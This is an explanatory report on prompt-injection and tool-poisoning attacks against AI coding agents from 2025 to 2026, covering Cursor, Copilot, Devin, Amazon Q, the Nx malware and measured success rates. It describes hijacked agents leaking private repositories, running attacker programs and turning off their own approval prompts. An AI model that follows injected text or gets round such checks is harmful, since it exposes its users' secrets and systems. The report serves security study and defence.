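# Security weaknesses of AI coding agents and the gap between what their makers claim and what they do

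## How AI coding agents work and where outside text enters them

An AI coding agent is a language model combined with software that lets it read files, run commands and change code over many steps. Well-known examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent works through the project until it has a result. To do this, it needs much of the developer's access, including the source code, the command line and often the keys to other services. This access means an agent can delete work, leak secrets or run a hostile program, either by mistake or because an attacker steered it. Vendors offer safeguards against this, and since 2024 academics and security companies have tested how well they work. Many of these security companies sell protection against the flaws they report.

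*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), a review of 78 studies, divides the development of programming assistants into three stages. From 2020 to 2022, code completion tools proposed the next few lines, and the programmer accepted or ignored them. Chat assistants, from 2022 to 2024, could discuss a whole problem, but the user still had to copy the code and carry out each suggested step. As Granados (2026) puts it in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, "you become its hands". In agents, which date from 2024, a program takes the user's place and carries out the steps in the model's text.

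### The agent loop

Engineers call that program the harness. It builds the model's input, carries out the model's requests and enforces permissions. Anthropic writes in its user glossary that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." OpenAI's harness works the same way, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by one of the company's engineers, describes it in detail.

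The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step, whoever wrote it. In Codex, the context is a list of items, each with a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. From highest to lowest, the roles are system, developer, user, and assistant. The vendor's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, are near the top of the context, along with definitions of the available tools. These tools are a shell for running commands, a planning tool, web search, and anything the user has added. Codex then inserts a message about file permissions and when to ask before running a command, followed by instructions gathered from several sources and a note of the current folder. The user's request comes last.

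The model processes the whole list and produces text. It may reason at length before it acts, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much. It then outputs either a closing message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to run a named function, such as reading a file. The model cannot open a file itself. The harness performs every action on the computer in response to the model's text.

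The harness checks permission before it acts. Claude Code checks the request against deny, ask and allow rules, in that order, and applies the first match. If the request passes, the harness runs the function, adds the result to the context as more text and sends everything back to the model. Bolin notes that the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times for a single user request, and it stops when the model produces a message without a tool call.

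As the agent works, its context grows, and a sentence from the third file it read is still there at the fortieth step. Near the model's size limit, the harness compacts the conversation into a summary. Anthropic's user guide, *How Claude Code works*, warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost at that point, and it advises putting lasting rules in a project file, which the harness rereads from disk. This matters for security because a line in the project file can outlast one that the user typed.

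### Who wrote the context: a failing test

Suppose a small online shop's price-rounding test starts to fail, and the developer types "fix the failing tests". According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Code might then run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. By the end, the agent's context contains text written by many people.

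| Text in the context | Who wrote it | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and descriptions of built-in tools | Vendor | Before the request |
| Names and descriptions of added tools | Tool maker | Before the request, or on first use |
| Rules file with the shop's coding conventions | Project, meaning anyone able to change the file | Before the request |
| Notes from earlier sessions | The model | Before the request |
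| "Fix the failing tests" | User | With the request |
| Error output | Project, and the makers of any library the test calls | After the first test run |
| Source files | Project and its past contributors, or strangers where the shop has copied in outside code | When the agent reads them |
| A bug report or web page about the error | Stranger | If the agent looks one up |

The user typed only one line of all this and doesn't see much of the rest. Anthropic tells users that the context includes content that never appears in their terminal, and its *Explore the context window* describes the system prompt as "Always loaded first. You never see it."

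The roles do not properly distinguish these authors either. Claude Code delivers the project's rules file as a user message after the system prompt, and Codex gives the user role to the instructions it gathers from several sources. If the developer downloaded the shop's code from a public site, a stranger may have written the rules file, and that text then has the same rank as the user's own messages.

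### Rules files, skills, plugins and MCP

A rules file gives the agent standing instructions for one project. Claude Code looks for a file named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, the second being a name that other agents also use. The model will probably follow a line such as "never touch the payment code", but no mechanism enforces it. A developer who needs certainty has to use a permission rule or a hook, a handler that the harness itself triggers at a fixed point, such as before every file edit.

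Skills package instructions and scripts for one kind of task, such as preparing a release. The model receives short descriptions of the skills at the start and the full text of a skill once it is in use. A plugin is an installable bundle that can hold skills, hooks and connections to outside tools, so a single installation may add text and running code from an author the developer has never heard of. Maloyan and Namiot compared the extension systems of Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor and Codex and found that only Copilot's marketplace had a review process.

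Outside tools mostly connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. A program known as an MCP server offers a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema of the inputs it expects. The tool description matters most here, because the model relies on it to work out what a tool does and when to call it. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), defines the description as "human-readable", yet its everyday reader is a model, and few users look at it. (Vendors can plant descriptions too: decoy tools are false definitions that a vendor adds to spoil the data of anyone copying its model's traffic.)

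MCP standardizes how programs list and call tools, but it does not guarantee that the tools are safe. The specification recommends ("SHOULD") but does not require ("MUST") that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. A server can change its list of tools after the user has reviewed it. Servers can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but harnesses must treat these labels as untrusted unless the server is trusted. The protocol's maintainers explained in March 2026 that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They added that no harness yet displayed the labels in its approval prompts. Anthropic reviews the servers in its own directory against listing criteria but states that it does not security-audit any MCP server.

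### What approval prompts and sandboxes promise

An approval prompt is a harness's request for the user's permission to take an action. In Manual mode, Claude Code starts with read-only permissions and asks before it edits a file, runs a test or executes most commands. When someone opens an unfamiliar folder, it first shows a trust dialog and holds back some of the folder's settings until the user accepts. Both give the user a chance to refuse. Claude Code also asks before its file tools leave the project folder, but Anthropic's security page describes this boundary as a permission prompt, so a shell command that the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can.

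This promise also depends on the person reading the prompt. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are surely harmless, so the figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. A classifier, a second model that judges the action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers worked in a made-up environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them careless, and Anthropic published the numbers to justify a product change. Even so, these limitations probably don't account for such a large gap.

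On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans. In this mode, the classifier filters commands instead of Claude Code asking the user about them. The classifier let through 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's own test. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what the agent's commands can reach. The operating system enforces these limits, so they do not depend on the model's judgement or on anyone's attention. In Claude Code's sandbox, as Anthropic described it in May 2026, commands could by default write only inside the project folder and contact only approved internet domains, though they could read nearly the whole computer. Both limits are necessary. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send private keys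 to an attacker, and without the limit on writing files, it could tamper with the system to regain network access.

Anthropic wrote on the same page that if an attacker manipulates the agent, the sandbox "ensures your system remains secure". The rest of the page shows that this claim is too strong. The sandbox covered only shell commands and the programs they start. If it could not start, Claude Code displayed a warning and ran the commands without it, unless an administrator had changed a setting. Elsewhere Anthropic confirms that the built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks run directly on the user's machine, and it offers other setups that enclose the whole harness. Codex has a similar gap, since its sandbox applies to its own shell tool and Bolin notes that MCP servers must enforce their own guardrails.

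### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

These safeguards are outside the model because the model has no reliable defence of its own against prompt injection. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains the difficulty by comparing prompt injection with a much older problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of database language into a web form, and the database executes it. Programmers have long been able to prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's data separately, so that the database engine never interprets the data as a command.

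A language model has no such second channel. It does not distinguish data from instructions "under the hood", according to an NCSC official quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. The system prompt, the request, the source code and the bug report all become one sequence of tokens, which the model continues. The roles that Bolin describes are marks within that sequence. Training can teach a model to give weight to these marks, but Maloyan and Namiot find that this reduces attacks without eliminating them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC advises accepting that the problem may never go away completely and limiting the harm a successful attack can do.

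In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing. In early cases, users coaxed a chatbot into revealing its system prompt or dropping its content rules. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described the indirect form, in which the attacker stays out of the conversation and leaves text where a model is likely to fetch it. The victim is a user who asked an innocent question. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications, and argued that letting a model process untrusted text resembles running an unknown program. Their description of the problem has lasted better than the systems they attacked, which are long out of date, and their comparison fits an agent with a command line much better than it fit Bing.

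Researchers do not quite agree on which prompt injections count as direct. In *Takedown*, a study of eight coding agents, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) at the South Korean university KAIST count a hostile rules file or tool description as direct injection, whereas Maloyan and Namiot class rules files as indirect. It seems more useful to classify injections by who wrote the text. A developer who downloads a project wrote neither its rules file nor its bug reports, so an injection in either is indirect. On this view, tool poisoning is indirect prompt injection that an attacker places in a tool's description or output.

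Maloyan and Namiot rank attackers by what they can do. Those at the lowest level need only post a bug report, a proposed change, a code comment or a web page. Those at the next level publish tools or skills, and those at the highest can also intercept network traffic. None of them needs access to the user's computer or to the vendor's system prompt. Testers measure the danger by the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. The more demanding tests use adaptive attacks, which the tester adjusts to the particular defence.

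### Four trust boundaries

Maloyan and Namiot list four boundaries that a secure agent would maintain. One is the user–agent boundary, which requires the user's instructions to take precedence over outside content. In the shop example, a comment in a source file should never override the user's instruction to "fix the failing tests". Roles are the main attempt to enforce this boundary, but the rules file already makes it less clear.

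An agent should treat whatever a tool returns as untrusted data. This is hard because the agent loop adds every result to the same context as the user's request. Some harnesses filter results before adding them to the context. For most web pages, Claude Code has a separate model call read the page and passes only that call's answer to the agent. In auto mode, it also scans tool results for suspicious instructions.

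The tool–tool boundary should stop one tool from influencing another. In their post, the MCP maintainers argue that the risk comes from combinations of tools rather than from individual bad ones. They draw on the programmer Simon Willison, who warned of agents that have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send messages out. A tool that searches email may be harmless until the user adds a second tool, from a different maker, that can post to the web. Labels on the individual tools would not reveal this problem, and neither maker would have done anything wrong.

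Finally, the session boundary should keep past sessions from affecting the security of the present one, but agents cross it by design. Claude Code saves notes about the user's corrections and preferences and loads the first part of them at the start of each session, and a user can approve a command permanently. Both features are convenient, but they also allow a mistake or an attack in one session to affect later ones.

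According to Maloyan and Namiot, 73% of tested platforms fail to enforce at least one boundary adequately. That figure deserves little weight because they ran no replication experiments, and their platform comparison covers five products, which can't produce a share of 73%. They also count 42 attack techniques in their abstract but 31 in their introduction. The boundaries are still a good checklist, because a vendor's product either enforces each one or leaves it to the model.

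### Three kinds of weakness, and how finders report them

Coding agents fail in three ways, each of which needs a different kind of fix. In prompt injection, the model follows instructions from the wrong text. The harness may be working exactly as designed, so correcting a single line of code will not fix the problem. The vendor can only retrain the model, filter its input or restrict what it can do.

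A harness can also contain ordinary software bugs. It might misread a file path and let the agent write outside the project folder, or fail to show an approval prompt that its own rules require. Such bugs long predate language models, and a vendor can usually fix one with a new release. Attackers often need both injected text to make the agent attempt a harmful action and a harness bug that lets the action through.

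The remaining kind needs no attacker in the session, because the agent itself writes insecure code. Suppose the failing test in the shop concerned the search box. An agent could make it pass with code that pastes the visitor's words straight into a database command. The user would be satisfied, but the shop would now have the SQL injection flaw that the NCSC described. Neither a sandbox nor an approval prompt protects the shop's customers from that flaw, so someone has to review the code.

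People who find a flaw in a product normally report it to the vendor privately and withhold the details for an agreed period, often about 90 days, while the vendor prepares a fix, or patch. Lee and colleagues followed this custom when they replaced the names of all eight agents with codes because disclosure was still under way. The vendor or another authorised body may give the flaw a CVE number, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw and look up which versions have it. A patch for software on the user's computer protects only those who install it, while a vendor can repair its own servers for everybody at once, sometimes without any public entry. CVE counts are a rough guide to how many vulnerabilities exist, since many never receive a number. Maloyan and Namiot write of over 30 CVEs in major coding assistants in one passage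 and of more than 30 vulnerabilities in another, although the two are not the same. The catalogue best suits bugs in the harness, because a model's tendency to follow a stranger's text seldom begins or ends with a particular version.

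## 2025: hidden instructions in tool descriptions, issues and rules files

At the start of 2025, prompt injection against coding agents was mainly something researchers demonstrated. By the end of August, a hacker had slipped instructions for an agent into an official Amazon release, and thieves had used the AI tools on developers' computers to search for secrets. Over the same months, researchers kept finding the same few design mistakes in different products.

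### Tool descriptions that only the model reads

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term tool poisoning on April 1, about four months after MCP's release. Invariant, a Zurich company that sells security software for agents, had noticed that harnesses typically show the user a tool's name and perhaps a simplified description, but give the model the full description. The tool's author can therefore write instructions to the model where the user is unlikely to look.

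Invariant tested this on Cursor with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the model to read private files on the user's computer, including login keys, and pass their contents to the tool. Cursor asked for approval before calling the tool, but the prompt shortened the call, and even the expanded view left out the stolen key, so a careful user would have approved what looked like a sum.

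A server can also change a tool's description after the user has approved the tool, so approving the original description doesn't protect the user against later versions. Invariant calls this a rug pull and compares it with an older problem in package indexes, the public collections from which programmers install other people's code. Someone uploads a harmless package, waits until people trust it and then adds hostile code.

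One tool's description can change how an agent uses a different tool. The researchers connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one that could send email and a malicious one that again offered only an addition tool. The malicious tool's description contained a false rule about email. Cursor then sent every message to the attacker's address, even when the user had named another recipient. The agent did not have to call the malicious tool. The changed address appeared only in the details of the email call. In Maloyan and Namiot's terms, nothing enforced the tool–tool boundary.

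Invariant described this as a critical vulnerability in MCP and listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Zapier and Cursor among the companies and products affected. However, both of its experiments used Cursor, and it gave no attack success rate. It based the wider claim on the argument that any harness that hides tool descriptions from users has the same weakness. That argument is sound, but it gives little indication of how often a given model would follow the hidden instructions. Invariant also had a commercial interest in the problem. Ten days later, Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced a scanner for these attacks.

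The company advised harness makers to show users each tool's full description, to pin each tool to a known version so that any change is visible, and to limit how far one server's text can affect the use of another's tools. None of this advice depended on the company's own products.

Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) reported in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor also had a rug-pull flaw. Cursor asked the user to approve each MCP server in a project once, then trusted the server's name. If someone later changed the program behind that name, Cursor ran the new program without asking. The attacker needed permission to change the project's files, so the danger was greatest for teams that share a project. The researchers' employer, the security company Check Point, told Cursor about the flaw on July 16. Version 1.3 fixed it on July 29, although the release notes did not mention it. In Check Point's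 tests of the new version, even adding a space to the server's settings brought up a new approval prompt.

That fix addresses only part of Invariant's warning. The settings on the user's computer specify where to find a server, but the server supplies the tool descriptions, and a remote server can rewrite them without changing those settings.

### A public issue and a token with too much reach

Tool poisoning requires a dishonest toolmaker. In May, Invariant showed that an agent could leak private data through tools that were entirely honest.

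The demonstration used GitHub, the site where many developers store and share code. Each project has a repository, which is either public or private. Anyone with an account can open an issue on a public repository, usually to report a bug or ask for a feature. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read issues and files and submit pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), published on May 26, describes a test account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories. The researchers posted an issue on the game's repository that contained instructions for an agent, then asked Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, to look at the open issues. The model, Claude 4 Opus, followed the instructions, read the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request on the public repository, where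 anyone could see it. The leaked details included the name of a private project and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

The agent could do this because of its access token, which a program presents to GitHub instead of a password. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the server works on the user's account and so gives the agent access to private information. Summarising issues on a public game requires only permission to read them, but the test account's token also gave access to the private repositories and allowed the agent to publish. GitHub had no reason to refuse any of the requests, since the account's owner had the right to make them. If the token had covered only the game, the injected text might still have misled the model, but the agent would have had nothing private to publish.

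In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for this combination of private data, malicious instructions and a way to send information out. GitHub's server supplied all three without a tool from another maker.

It is harder to say which assurance failed here than in the Cursor cases. Invariant announced "a critical vulnerability with the official GitHub MCP server", but further down its researchers write that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub alone cannot solve the problem. Claude Desktop also asked users to confirm individual tool calls by default. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* points out that users who read each request could have stopped the leak, though its headline includes the words "no obvious fix". Invariant had already argued that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. It gave no figures,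 but Anthropic later found that users approve nearly all permission prompts, which makes the claim easy to believe.

In a partial response, GitHub (2025) announced on August 13 that its server now checks data going to and from public repositories for passwords, tokens and similar secrets. The check is free and probably stops some of the most damaging leaks. It would probably not have stopped Invariant's demonstration, because a salary and a moving plan do not look like a password. Invariant recommends restricting an agent to one repository per session, and it sells software that enforces such a rule. A user can get much of the same benefit by giving the agent a token with narrower access, though this is less convenient.

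### Devin and a vendor that stopped answering

Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, tested Devin, an agent with much more freedom. Its maker, Cognition, promoted it as the first AI software engineer. Devin works on its own remote machine, and users can send it a task through the workplace chat service Slack and leave it to work alone.

For Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, Rehberger bought a month's access and asked Devin to investigate a GitHub issue he had written. The issue led Devin to a website he controlled, where it downloaded and ran a program that gave him remote control of the machine. The program did not start at first because of a permissions error, but Devin fixed the error without help and tried again, so its persistence in debugging helped the attack succeed.

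Devin's separate machine protected the developer's laptop but not the passwords and keys that users store with Devin for its work. In Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*, Rehberger extracted such secrets through the command line, the browser and the chat window. Devin had unrestricted internet access by default, so it lacked the network limit that a sandbox needs. One route failed, apparently because Cognition had turned off link previews for Devin's messages in Slack. Rehberger demonstrated the attacks on his own account and gave no measured success rate, although he remarks that attacks often worked on the first try once an agent had reached a hostile site.

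Rehberger reported the problems to Cognition on April 6, 2025, and the company acknowledged them a few days later. It then didn't answer his questions about a fix and a joint publication date. After more than 120 days, longer than the customary 90, he published his findings on his own. He had advised Cognition to block outgoing connections by default, to ask for approval outside the chat before sensitive actions, and to warn customers against connecting Devin to a company's private network.

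It is unclear how much has changed since. Adversa AI's *Devin Agent Security Risks*, a profile online in August 2026, describes a default setup that still has no filter for incoming text and no approval prompts for actions. Adversa sells AI security, and its profile draws on earlier independent research, so it is weak evidence that anyone repeated Rehberger's attack on a current version.

The Devin posts belonged to a series in which Rehberger published about one report a day during August. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists the others he had published by the middle of the month, which covered ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor, Amp, OpenHands, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules. Other vendors responded to him better than Cognition did. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, published an advisory on October 7 about his findings in two of its coding products, Amazon Q Developer and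 Kiro. Amazon Q had run certain commands without the user's confirmation, which AWS began requiring in a version released on July 17. AWS stressed that an attack needed an open chat session and deliberate access to a malicious file, but this is a modest obstacle because these products routinely open files.

### Agents that could change their own settings

Researchers found that Cursor and Copilot asked the user before running a command, but let the agent write to files that affected which programs would run or whether the harness would ask. Vendors could fix this mistake with an ordinary update.

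The CVE Program's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), the catalogue entry for CVE-2025-54135, attributes the Cursor flaw to an inconsistent approval rule. The agent needed approval to edit some sensitive settings files, but not to create them. An agent influenced by an attacker could therefore add an MCP server to a project that had none, which meant running a program. The entry rates the severity at 8.6 out of 10. According to Cursor's own advisory, which SecurityWeek quotes, an attacker would also need a successful prompt injection, so the harness bug let an attacker use misleading text to take control of the developer's computer.

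Aim Labs, which found the flaw, showed how easily such text could reach Cursor. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes a message in a public Slack channel that Cursor read through an ordinary MCP server. Whoever posted it needed no access to the project. Abu's account of the bug differs from the official one, though in both the user had no real chance to refuse the agent's suggested changes. Abu writes that the changes took effect while the user was still deciding whether to accept them, so refusing came too late.

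Aim reported the flaw on July 7, and Cursor merged a patch the next day. The patch reached users in version 1.3 on July 29, the date The Hacker News (2025) also gives for the fix. The catalogue lists version 1.3.9 as the fixed version instead, so 1.3.9 is safer to rely on. On August 5, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation.

The corresponding Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-53773, let the agent turn off its own approval prompts. Rehberger noticed that Copilot could write to files in the project folder without approval, and that an experimental setting in one of those files could disable all the prompts. He demonstrates in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* that a prompt injection could make the agent change this setting and then run commands on the developer's computer.

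Rehberger informed Microsoft on June 29. The company confirmed the problem, told him some weeks later that it was already tracking it, and released a fix on August 12. At least two other researchers, Markus Vervier and Ari Marzouk, had found the flaw independently, which suggests that a determined attacker could have found it too. The CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) rates the severity at 7.8 and lists version 17.14.12 of Visual Studio 2022 as the fixed version. Rehberger had demonstrated the flaw in VS Code, a different Microsoft editor. The entry does not list VS Code as affected, so anyone who searched the catalogue only for that editor could have missed it. CISA again recorded no exploitation.

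GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin tested several models in Copilot Chat. The Stack reports that Claude Sonnet 4 resisted best but that he could still trick it reliably. He concluded that, for now, users must keep watching what the model does.

The rules file of a downloaded project can also contain a prompt injection. The Hacker News describes such a case in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. Google fixed the flaw on July 25. Researchers later used AIShellJack, a collection of test attacks, to measure how often agents follow malicious instructions in such files.

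### Amazon Q: a tampered release

Researchers found and reported all the cases described so far. In July 2025, however, someone put hostile instructions into a product that Amazon then shipped to its customers.

The product was the Amazon Q Developer extension, which adds Amazon's coding assistant to VS Code. It is open source, so outsiders can propose changes to its code. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* dates the malicious change to July 13 and its release, in version 1.84.0, to July 17. The change added instructions for an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. 404 Media broke the story in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. It reported that the hacker claimed to be exposing Amazon's "security theater", and judged that the commands probably would not have worked.

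Amazon's first public statement gave little sign that customers had received the malicious code. The July 23 version of AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) said that someone had "attempted" a code modification and that the issue "did not affect any production services or end-users". Two days later, AWS revised the bulletin to confirm that the code had gone out with the extension and to explain that a syntax error had prevented it from running. It may be literally true that no user was harmed, but the first version left out what users most needed to know, which was that the code was on their computers.

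The revised bulletin also explains that an automated build system held a GitHub token with broader rights than it needed. The attacker used the token to add code to the repository, and the release process included that code automatically. Invariant had shown the danger of giving an agent a broad token in May, and here the same kind of mistake in a conventional build system let an attacker reach the agent's users. Customers rely on an official release to contain only what the vendor has approved, and approval prompts and careful reading of tool descriptions can't replace that assurance.

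TechRadar reported that the extension had nearly one million installs in total, which is only an upper limit on how many people received version 1.84.0. AWS found no changes to any customer's systems. The attacker's error had prevented harm, not any safeguard in the product. AWS replaced the credentials, withdrew the bad version, issued a clean version 1.85.0 and told customers to remove the old one, which still contained the inactive code. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-8217. McLaughlin wrote in The Information that AWS failed the test if the hacker wanted to see whether Amazon would own up to a security problem.

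### Nx: malware that put installed agents to work

People who installed Nx a month later fared worse. Nx is a popular set of tools for building software, which developers install from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. According to the Nx team's own account, Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, attackers exploited a flaw in the project's automated GitHub workflows on August 26, stole the token that allowed publication on npm and used it to release malicious versions. These stayed available for four hours. Nx has about six million installs a week, so the attack could have reached many people, but that figure doesn't show how many it did reach.

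Some victims did not choose to install the malicious version. On August 27, the Nx team discovered that its own VS Code extension had been installing malicious versions automatically, according to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*. The team released a corrected extension the same day.

Once installed, the malware searched the computer for passwords, tokens and keys and posted them in a new public repository on the victim's GitHub account. Most of this was conventional code, but unusually, the malware also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it instructed the model to search the computer for files that might be worth stealing. It started the tool with approval prompts turned off, an option vendors provide so that agents can work unattended.

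Unlike in the demonstrations earlier in the year, the attackers' program was already running with the user's rights. It could type a request as the user would, so the attackers did not need to hide text in an issue and hope that a model would mistake it for the user's instruction. A harness has no good way to tell such a request from one the user typed. Its approval prompts protect the user from the agent, but not from another program on the same computer that can turn them off.

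Two security companies that sell leak-detection products, Wiz and GitGuardian, examined the leaked data. GitHub had deleted most of the repositories by the time GitGuardian wrote its analysis, but GitGuardian's monitoring also covers deleted files. The two companies' figures don't fully agree. The table compares those in Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* with the counts GitGuardian (2025) published between August 27 and 29.

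| Measure | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| First wave: accounts or repositories with leaked secrets | Over 1,700 users | 1,079 repositories |
| First wave: distinct secrets | Over 2,000 | 2,349 |
| Victims with an AI command-line tool | About 50% | 33% |
| AI search produced what the attackers wanted | Under a quarter of cases | 95 of 366 systems |
| Second wave: private repositories made public | Over 6,700 | 10,767 |

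The two companies' figures probably differ because each managed to copy different repositories and counted different things. Wiz collected data for over a thousand cases and treated them as a sample of the whole. The companies report similar numbers of secrets and similarly weak performance by the AI search. Their counts of private repositories differ widely, so it is safest to say that the attackers exposed several thousand.

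The AI search contributed little to this damage. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the roughly 20,000 files the search collected, compared with more than 2,000 secrets leaked overall. In many cases, the model searched only Nx's own folder and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files.

GitGuardian emphasised that many models had refused to take part and called this a possibly unintended but valuable security control. Wiz's breakdown suggests that refusal was only one of many obstacles. Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests. A similar share of Gemini's attempts failed because Gemini could not, by default, read files outside its working folder. Other attempts stopped because the victim had run out of credit or had never accepted Claude's option to skip approval prompts. The attackers also rewrote their request twice during the four hours, and one new wording made refusals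 more frequent. A more careful attacker would have learned from that, so the low success rate in August 2025 does not indicate how well the next such program would do.

The stolen tokens did more harm than the AI tools. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had removed the repositories that displayed them. From August 28, the attackers used leaked tokens to enter at least 480 accounts, two thirds of them belonging to organisations, and make private repositories public. Wiz saw another attack on August 31 that exposed over 500 repositories belonging to one organisation. GitHub had revoked most of the remaining tokens by the evening of August 30, but more than 40% of the leaked npm tokens still worked when Wiz published its analysis.

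GitLab's *CVE-2025-10894* (2025) lists the malicious packages. The Nx team has closed the route the attackers used. It now requires a person to approve every release, no longer publishes with a stored token, and does not let outside contributors start automated jobs without permission. Changing the AI tools would have made little difference to the victims, because ordinary code had already taken most of what they lost.

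### IDEsaster

In December, Marzouk published the broadest review of the year, after six months of testing AI IDEs (code editors with a built-in agent) and agents that developers add to an existing editor. The Hacker News (2025) reports that he found over 30 vulnerabilities, which he named IDEsaster, affecting Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline, among others. Marzouk was most surprised that several "universal attack chains" worked on every AI IDE he tested.

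Those attack chains combined a prompt injection with a legitimate feature of the editor, and Marzouk counted a combination as a flaw if it could steal data or run an attacker's code. The Copilot flaw from August fits this pattern. A settings file inside the project folder is harmless while only the developer edits it, but it becomes dangerous once an agent that reads strangers' text can edit it too. Many products share features because they build on the same editors or copy them, which helps explain how one method could work on all of them.

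Finding flaws in every product tested is a strong result, but the products were popular ones picked by one researcher, not a random sample of coding agents. The total of 30 flaws can also count the same mistake more than once, since a mistake shared by several products can get a separate entry for each. The review also assumes the injection has already succeeded, so it shows what a misled agent could do in these editors but doesn't measure how often a model would follow the injected text.

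Twenty-four of the flaws received CVE numbers, but a CVE number does not show whether a fix exists. Vendors responded differently even to related flaws. AWS added a confirmation step to Amazon Q and published an advisory that also covered Kiro. Cursor fixed its approval rules within weeks of the July reports, in one case without telling users why they should update.

On November 27, Marzouk announced in a post preserved by the vulnerability tracker Intruder that he had found a way around Microsoft's August fix for CVE-2025-53773 in Copilot, and that Microsoft had recently released a second fix. The new flaw has its own entry, CVE-2025-64660, and developers who had installed the August update needed to update again.

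## How often attacks succeed and how well defences hold, 2025 to 2026

Most demonstrations in 2025 showed that an attack could work but did not measure how often it did. Developers who want to run an agent on a stranger's code also need to know the success rate. Published rates range from 0% to 100%, and much of that variation comes from how researchers and vendors set up their tests.

### AIShellJack and Takedown

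Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, built the AIShellJack tests of malicious rules files from 314 harmful actions in an open-source collection that security teams use to check their monitoring software. They reworded each action as a neutral-sounding instruction and added it to a rules file of the kind developers share online. Then they asked the agent to reorganise an open-source project according to the rules, and logged every command it ran. The five projects they used had between 1,400 and 10,000 lines of code.

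The overall success rates that Liu and colleagues report range from 41% to 84%, depending on the product, model and project. In Cursor's Auto mode, in which Cursor chooses the model, attacks succeeded in 66.9% to 84.1% of tests across the five projects. On one project, with both products using Claude 4 Sonnet, attacks succeeded in 69.1% of tests in Cursor and 52.2% in GitHub Copilot. Copilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 41.1%. Average success in Auto mode also varied with the attacker's goal, from 55.6% for sending data out to 93.3% for gaining initial access, although only three of the 314 actions were aimed at initial access.

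These numbers describe old versions from 2025, Cursor 1.2.2 and Copilot in VS Code 1.102. Cursor fixed two approval flaws in its next release, 1.3. A later article, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), repeated the figures for the same versions.

Some design choices probably raised the success rate. The researchers turned approval prompts off, and they counted an attack as successful if the agent ran the intended command, even if the command did not have its full effect. The command had its full effect in 89.6% of the successful attacks they checked by hand. But they barely disguised their instructions, so a skilled attacker might do better. When the researchers cut some of the wording that made an instruction look legitimate, at most one attack in 20 worked.

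AIShellJack ran without approval prompts, so it can't show whether the prompts would have stopped the attacks. *Takedown* comes closer to answering that. Lee and colleagues intercepted the traffic between eight agents and their models, and reverse-engineered the software where they could, to find ways that hostile text could lead to a harmful action. They found 15 security issues. By combining them, they ran commands of their choice in five of the eight agents, in the default settings and without user approval. In four, they could also steal data from outside the project folder.

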